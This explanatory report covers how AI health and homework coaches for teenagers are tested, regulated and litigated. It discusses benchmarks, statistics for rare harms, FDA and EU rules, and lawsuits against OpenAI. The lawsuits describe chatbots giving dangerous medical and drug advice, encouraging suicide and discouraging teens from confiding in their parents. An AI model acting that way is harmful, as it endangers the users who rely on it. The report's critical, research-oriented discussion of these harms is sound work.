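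After its early tests, Google released the Fitbit chatbot to volunteers. About 13,300 people used it over five months, and researchers collected 383 survey responses, interviewed 30 users and asked 20 to keep diaries. Users liked seeing trends in their data but complained that the chatbot couldn't use all of it, sometimes told them the obvious and didn't remember earlier conversations. Many didn't know what to ask. Google then built an expanded version, Ask Coach, with memory, more types of data and suggested questions.

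These findings are all about usefulness. Winslow and colleagues don't report what share of answers the clinical raters judged harmful, so the paper is a good guide to running a test but doesn't show that the coach was safe. The volunteers were US adults who paid for Fitbit Premium, and teenagers would probably use such a coach differently.

After release, the developer needs a record of real incidents that includes what happened, how serious it was, which version of the model was running and, with permission, the conversation. It also needs to count conversations, because ten reports from 1,000 conversations are more worrying than ten from a million. A button for reporting bad answers will miss most injuries that develop slowly, so the developer should also record any that users mention at the coach's regular reviews, and give doctors and schools an easy way to report problems. Herlin wants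 companies to share anonymised usage data, which outside researchers can't currently see.

### What current benchmarks leave out

Several benchmarks for comparing models now cover children or health, but each leaves out something that an AI coach needs.

| Benchmark | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE-Teen* | 983 versions of conversations with simulated 13- to 17-year-olds | Schoolwork, over-refusal and weeks of use |
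| KORA | Models' replies to simulated children aged 7 to 17, including requests for homework | The filters and settings of the finished app |
| KORA Apps | 11 real apps, with simulated children aged 10 to 17 | Long use, and languages other than English |
| KIDBench, by Arif and colleagues | 500 questions and 100 longer scenarios for ages 7 to 11 | Teenagers |
| HealthBench, by OpenAI | 5,000 health conversations, with checklists written by doctors | How the model behaved earlier in the conversation |

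TechRound reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create HealthBench, and that each model answers only the last question in a conversation. The test can show whether a model knows what to advise about chest pain, but not whether the model would have asked about the pain in the first place.

In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria, or 24.9% with instructions that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put a teenager's safety first. A chatbot counted as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of the same scenario, so neither figure is the chance that a single conversation goes wrong. Without the instructions, the failure rate for individual versions was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

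Telling a model the user's age also helped in other tests. It raised KORA's scores by an average of 26 points, and every model that Arif and colleagues tested improved. Some of the low scores without an age are unfair, though, because an adult-level answer is reasonable when nothing in the question suggests that a child is asking.

KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that 47% of 1,144 conversations failed, and that apps built for school did better than companion and assistant apps. KORA had the advantage of testing the apps themselves, but it held only four conversations per risk with each app. An app that mishandled one in ten conversations about eating disorders would still pass all four about 66% of the time.

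### What zero harmful messages can prove

In the first Eedi trial, reviewers found no harmful content in the 3,617 messages that Google's tutoring model drafted, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. This doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Suppose every message has the same chance *p* of being harmful, whatever happened in the others. The chance of seeing no harmful messages in 3,617 is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,617 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

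(1 − *p*)^3,617 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,617 ≈ 0.0008

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

The trial found no harmful messages among 3,617, which puts the upper bound on the rate of harmful messages at about 0.08%, or about 830 in a million. A single harmful message would have raised the bound to about 0.13%. The true rate could be far lower, but this trial is too small to show it. A developer would need 30,000 messages with no harmful ones to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

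The calculation also assumes that future messages resemble those in the test, so a trial of maths tutoring gives no bound for a conversation with a girl who wants to skip dinner.

Even for maths, the 0.08% bound is probably too low. The messages went to at most 74 pupils, and messages to the same pupil tend to be similar. In the most extreme case, where each pupil's messages were either all safe or all harmful, there would be only 74 independent observations and the bound would be about 4%. The reviewers also didn't check the drafts that tutors had approved unchanged.

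### From an unsafe answer to an injury

The number of users harmed by unsafe answers depends on what share of users ask for advice, how often the answer is unsafe, how often users follow it, and how often following it causes harm. Multiplying the number of users by these four rates gives an estimate. The percentages below are invented and describe a million teenagers who use a chatbot over a year.

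| Step | Assumed chance | Teenagers remaining | What researchers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a weight-loss plan | 5% | 50,000 | Surveys cover diet questions in general |
| Receives bad advice | 20% | 10,000 | Persona tests give rates, often for older models |
| Follows it long enough to matter | 10% | 1,000 | Almost nothing |
| Is hurt as a result | 5% | 50 | Almost nothing |

Here 20% of the answers are unsafe, but only 0.1% of those who ask are hurt. The estimate of 50 injuries is very uncertain. If between 2% and 30% of people who get unsafe advice follow it, and between 1% and 10% of those are hurt, the total could be anywhere from 2 to 300. Measuring the share of unsafe answers more accurately would do little to narrow that range, so researchers would have to track real users.

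Each chance must also apply to the people who reached the previous step. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 people who receive bad diet advice have disordered eating. If 60% of them follow it and 30% of those are hurt, that makes 90 injuries. If 10% of the other 9,500 follow it and 1% of those are hurt, that adds about 10. Someone who multiplied the whole group's average chances would get about 31 injuries instead of 100, because the people most likely to follow the advice are also the most likely to be hurt by it.

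Using a cautious figure at every step overstates the overall risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining upper bounds from the rule of three compounds their pessimism. A developer should therefore calculate low, middle and high estimates, and state which steps are guesses.

### Weaknesses that published tests share

In most persona tests, an adult or a language model plays the young person. Four clinicians helped choose the model that played the teenagers in *SAFE-Teen*. They rated it "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but they were judging by how teenagers sound to adults. A real 14-year-old might send a photo of her lunch without explanation, or leave after the first line of the answer. Simulated users did better than real people in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment.

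Torney explains in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that most tests send messages directly to the underlying model, because this is cheap and easy to do at scale. These tests often miss the hidden instructions, filters, memory and parental controls in the app that teenagers use. Torney leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, where people hold the conversations through test accounts set to a particular age. This is closer to real use, but a full assessment can take weeks, and the company may change the product before the results appear. Most published percentages come from tests of models that companies have since replaced.

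Researchers often test a coach with prompts likely to make it fail. Suppose a coach fails on 50% of these test prompts and 1% of ordinary ones. If 2% of real questions resemble the test prompts, the coach fails on about 2% of real questions overall. Both failure rates are correct, but a parent who reads only the 50% figure will think the coach is dangerous half the time.

Researchers often score the answers in their own studies. Clark scored the therapy bots himself, and researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate labelled ChatGPT's answers. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents summarise medical evidence, states that its author drafted the scoring rules and that doctors have yet to finish reviewing them. An AI judge doesn't fully solve the problem. In *SAFE-Teen*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was both the judge and one of the chatbots tested. Scores would be more convincing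 if they came from outside raters who didn't know which product wrote each answer.

Few persona tests compare the chatbot with anything else. Suppose 10% of a coach's answers about supplements are unsafe. The coach is an improvement if 30% of the pages a teenager would otherwise find are unsafe, but it may not be if she would otherwise have bought nothing. Trials can include such comparisons. Bean and colleagues, for example, let some participants use a search engine. Auditors could try each persona's question on a search engine, a friend of the same age and a school nurse, then have the same raters judge all the answers without knowing which source each came from. Researchers would need a trial to learn what happens when teenagers get no advice.

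### Why auditors look for rare failures

Auditors can accept these criticisms and still defend their approach. KORA describes a low score as a sign of risk, not proof of harm to any one child. Similarly, crash tests show which cars protect people badly, even though they don't measure how often cars crash.

Rare failures also matter because so many people use these systems. OpenAI says that 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to Digital Health Insights. If one in a million of them received a dangerous answer, that would be 230 people of all ages each week. Jones and colleagues note that tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of questions, while deployed models handle billions a day. A random sample of ordinary questions of that size would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure, so auditors have to search for it.

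This is a good argument when the harm is severe or hard to undo. If a coach helps a girl hide an eating disorder even once, the developer should fix it without waiting to learn how often it happens. But the argument doesn't justify presenting a failure rate from provocative prompts as the risk to an ordinary user. An audit can avoid that mistake by describing each severe failure, with the number of attempts it took, and giving a separate failure rate for a random sample of young people's real questions.

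## Laws, company rules and liability

Suppose a small Californian company rents a language model from a larger company and uses it in an app that gives teenagers meal plans, training programmes and homework hints. No single law covers what the app tells a 15-year-old girl who uses it. Whether medical device rules apply depends mostly on what the company claims the app is for. Chatbot laws deal mainly with how human the app seems, and consumer law with whether the advertising was true.

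### How a diet coach can avoid medical review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and software can be a device. But under federal law, software is not a device if it is intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January, explains how the agency interprets this exclusion.

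A company can sell its app as a wellness product if it promises that the app will "assist with weight loss goals", but not if it promises that the app will treat obesity or an eating disorder. In one example from its guidance, the FDA doesn't count software as a medical device when it records what people eat and alerts them, their family or their doctor to unhealthy eating.

A wellness product must also be low risk, which the FDA judges by whether it pierces the skin, is implanted, or involves an intervention or technology that could hurt someone without specific controls. The agency could argue that a severe diet is such an intervention, but its examples are things like sunlamps, lasers and blood sampling. An app that sets a 1,400 kcal target for a growing 15-year-old would probably count as low risk.

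Suppose the company advertises "healthy habits for teens". The girl tells the app that her doctor is worried about her blood sugar, and it cuts her carbohydrates and calories. A dietitian treating her might also change her diet, but would know her test results and see her again. The app has started to treat a medical problem, although the company never claimed that it would and no regulator has checked whether it does so safely.

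The guidance may not protect the company in that case. One passage excludes products that offer treatment guidance. But it comes after a discussion of sensors, and read literally it would exclude any product that refers to a specific disease, even though other parts of the guidance allow this. Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026), a law firm's commentary, also finds ambiguities in the new policy. The FDA warns that fitting the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

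The rules for sensors could also make warnings worse. If a watch reading is outside the usual range, a wellness product is allowed to suggest seeing a professional, but not to name a condition or call the reading abnormal. A cautious company might therefore make all its warnings vague. It would do better to keep its warnings clear and ask the FDA whether the feature needs review.

### Chatbot laws in the United States

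California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. A coach that remembers a user and chats like a friend could qualify, while a plain homework tool probably wouldn't. A company that runs a companion chatbot must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If it knows a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue.

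None of these duties concerns the quality of a diet. The break reminder would rarely appear, so a girl could get a new menu every evening without ever seeing one. OpenAI says teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

A second Californian law, AB 489, bars AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, licensing boards can act against both the developer of a product that does this and the company that deploys it. Naming an AI coach "Nurse Ana" would be risky, but the same coach could give the same calorie target as "Coach Ana" without breaking this law.

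The federal children's online privacy law requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13, so it doesn't cover a 15-year-old. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to check users' ages, and bar chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals. As with SB 243, much of its effect on a friendly AI fitness coach would depend on whether the coach counts as a companion.

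### Europe and British schools

In the EU, as in the US, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker states. Lifestyle software is outside the EU's device rules. Software that provides information for treatment decisions usually needs approval from an independent body. If it does, it is also high-risk under the EU AI Act and must meet requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

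Homework features can also be high-risk under the AI Act. An app is probably high-risk if a school uses it to grade pupils or decide what level they should study at, but probably not if it gives hints at home. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for education. The company would need to check which date now applies.

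Two simpler rules apply whatever the risk category. The company must make clear that users are talking to an AI, and must not exploit a child's age to distort her behaviour in a way likely to cause serious harm. An app that used guilt to keep a girl on a starvation diet might break the second rule, though a regulator would have to prove the link between the design and the harm.

In England, the Department for Education publishes safety standards for generative AI products used in schools. They cover filtering, monitoring, privacy and testing, and a January 2026 update added pupils' mental health, their cognitive development and manipulation by the software. For the homework feature, the standard on cognitive development means giving hints before answers. The standards address the AI's effects on pupils more directly than SB 243 does, but they are guidance for schools and their suppliers,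 so they don't protect a girl who uses the app on her own phone.

### What the model companies allow

The app company must also follow the terms of its model's supplier. The table gives the minimum age that Levy reports for OpenAI as of October 2026. The other entries describe terms and policies from late 2025 and early 2026, which the companies may have changed since then.

| Company | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Medical advice | Other rules on minors |
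|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | No tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is involved | No promotion of unhealthy dieting or exercise to minors |
| Google | 13 in most countries; younger with a parent-managed account | Users shouldn't rely on it for medical advice | Outside developers can't use Gemini in apps likely to attract under-18s |
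| Anthropic | 18 | A qualified professional must review medical guidance, but not wellness advice | Outside developers can serve minors if they add safeguards |
| Meta | 13 | Users shouldn't ask for professional advice, including medical advice | Teenagers lost access to AI characters in January 2026 but kept the assistant |

Under these terms, the app company couldn't have used Gemini. It could have used Claude to serve the girl, but Anthropic's exemption for wellness advice includes nutrition and exercise. That exemption leaves much the same gap as the FDA's policy, because a plan that is too strict for a teenager still counts as wellness advice.

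A separate health feature can have its own age limit. Google, for example, opened the preview of its Fitbit health coach only to adults. An age limit keeps teenagers' medical records out of the feature, but they can still ask the same health questions in an ordinary chat.

Terms of use also give a company less legal protection than they seem to. In many US states a minor can cancel a contract, so a clause limiting the company's liability may not bind a 15-year-old. A ban on medical advice in the terms can even help someone suing the company, because it suggests that the company knew such advice was dangerous.

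### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits as coordinated, with the same lawyers and long identical passages.

The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Their examples include dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. They also claim that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. Arizona also claims that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had told it.

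These claims rest mainly on consumer protection law, which generally doesn't require a state to prove that the product injured a particular child. The courts will have to decide whether OpenAI's safety statements were specific enough to count as promises, and whether they were likely to mislead parents. Persona tests could be useful evidence because they can show that a safeguard failed while the company was telling parents it worked.

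OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That is a fair response to anyone who treats a single bad answer as proof of negligence, but it is weaker against a claim of deception, because a company that knows its product is imperfect can tell parents how it fails.

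The eight states suing OpenAI want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A settlement could bring changes sooner. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial and settled claims by nearly every state. But a settlement with OpenAI would leave the legal questions unresolved for the next company that is sued.

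Florida sued first, on 1 June, and its case is broader. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* lists product liability, tort and consumer protection claims, and an allegation that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without verified parental consent. For the product liability claims, the court would have to decide whether a chatbot's answers are a product, whether the chatbot's design was defective, and whether the defect caused the harm. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that the state also wants the court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, and that OpenAI is trying to keep the case away from a state jury.

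Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to Florida by citing its safer version for minors, its age prediction and its tools for parents. The court may therefore have to consider when OpenAI introduced each safeguard, because one added in 2026 can't have protected a child in 2025.

Texas brought a similar consumer protection case in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California's November suit is about cybersecurity, so it won't settle anything about health advice. All these suits are at an early stage.

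### When advice becomes the practice of medicine

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He went into hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports his claim that ChatGPT's advice broke California law.

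Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) makes the same argument for Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor. In October 2024 he asked ChatGPT why his thigh went numb, and it gave possible reasons and told him to consult a doctor. By February 2025 it was offering him a treatment plan. According to the complaint, it later told him to stay in his recliner and to treat his dizzy spells as serious only after he had eight to ten more. In July 2025 he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused them.

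The first issue for a court is whether ChatGPT's advice amounts to practising medicine. Cooley's *AI chatbots medical claims draw regulatory scrutiny* (2026) quotes Pennsylvania's definition of medicine, which includes "the preservation of the health of man". Read literally, this definition would cover a magazine's diet column. A more workable test would be whether the advice was a plan or instruction for one person's illness, as in both men's accounts, rather than general information for any reader.

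Timing is another problem for the two men, because their complaints concern harm in 2025 and AB 489 took effect in January 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* lists a claim under California's new AI licensing rules among the eight in Winters' suit, but the older ban on unlicensed medical practice may matter more. Each man must also prove that he would have avoided the harm without the chatbot's advice.

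OpenAI's spokesman said of the Winters case that ChatGPT isn't designed to stand in for a health professional (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). Character.AI offers a similar defence in a suit Pennsylvania brought in May 2026 over chatbots that allegedly posed as licensed clinicians. It says its characters are fictional and points to disclaimers in every chat. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, thinks that defence may struggle because the chatbot made such specific claims about its credentials. Winters' case is harder to make on this point, because his main complaint is that ChatGPT acted like a doctor, which is easier to dispute than a false licence number.

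Law360 reports that Bowen Wan's family also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, as do Sam Nelson's parents. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, Nelson's parents argue in their complaint that the detailed drug advice he received fell short of OpenAI's own safety measures. A developer's internal tests can therefore become evidence. Testing is still worthwhile, because a company that never looked for an obvious danger would be in a worse position.

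Some of the remedies Winters wants could make chatbots less safe for teenagers. He asks the court to make ChatGPT refuse all diagnosis and treatment and automatically end the conversation in a medical emergency. But if a boy writes that his inhaler isn't working, the chatbot should tell him to call an ambulance, and it should stay available while he waits. A better order would require clear emergency instructions and forbid the chatbot from changing anyone's prescribed medicine.

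### School bans on student use

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* reports that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Most 15-year-olds are in high school, so the girl would be covered only in Los Angeles, and neither policy controls what she does on her own phone at home.

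The best argument for a ban is that students can learn less without noticing, as they did in the Turkish experiment. A classroom ban also gives teachers work they can trust and the district time to choose a product. The argument is strongest for younger children, who are still learning to read, write and calculate and are least able to spot a wrong answer.

The argument against a school ban is that it stops supervised use of AI but not unsupervised use. Students can still paste their homework into a chatbot in the evening, and those whose parents can't help them lose the only place where an adult might teach them to use AI well. A blanket ban would also rule out the lessons with Gemini that raised maths scores in Sierra Leone, and tutoring in which a teacher approves each message.

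Other places teach students about AI. *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) reports that 37 states have published guidance for schools. At a training session in Charleston, South Carolina, an instructor asked an AI tool for a world map, and it labelled Egypt "Sopth". She recommends this demonstration for students who trust AI too much. Utah trained more than 7,000 teachers in a year, and its districts must have AI policies by July 2027. Such training costs money, so poorer districts may get less of it, and nobody has yet shown that it stops students from copying answers.

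A ban on unsupervised chatbots in class is reasonable for young children while the evidence is so limited. For a 15-year-old, setting a rule on AI use for each assignment and regularly assigning work to be done without AI is likely to achieve more than a ban that applies only at school.

### A compliance checklist

The app company should:

1. Write down what each feature is for, then compare that with real conversations as well as the advertising. If the app advises users on a diagnosed condition, ask a medical device lawyer whether it needs review.
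2. Confirm that the model supplier's current terms allow users under 18 and this kind of health advice.
3. Tell users they are talking to an AI, avoid health professionals' titles, and publish the procedure for suicidal thoughts. In California, add the break reminders for minors if the app could count as a companion.
4. Get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13, and keep as little health data as possible about everyone else.
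5. Make only those safety claims that its own tests support, and keep the test records.
6. Before selling in the EU, check whether grading pupils or giving medical advice makes the app high-risk.

A school should check its district's rules before giving pupils accounts, ask the supplier how the app meets the relevant safety standards, and name the person who will receive alerts. Parents should check the minimum age and turn on the teen settings themselves. A clinician who recommends the app should first check whether any regulator has reviewed it for that patient's condition.

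Everyone on this list should check again when the law, the supplier's terms or the model changes.
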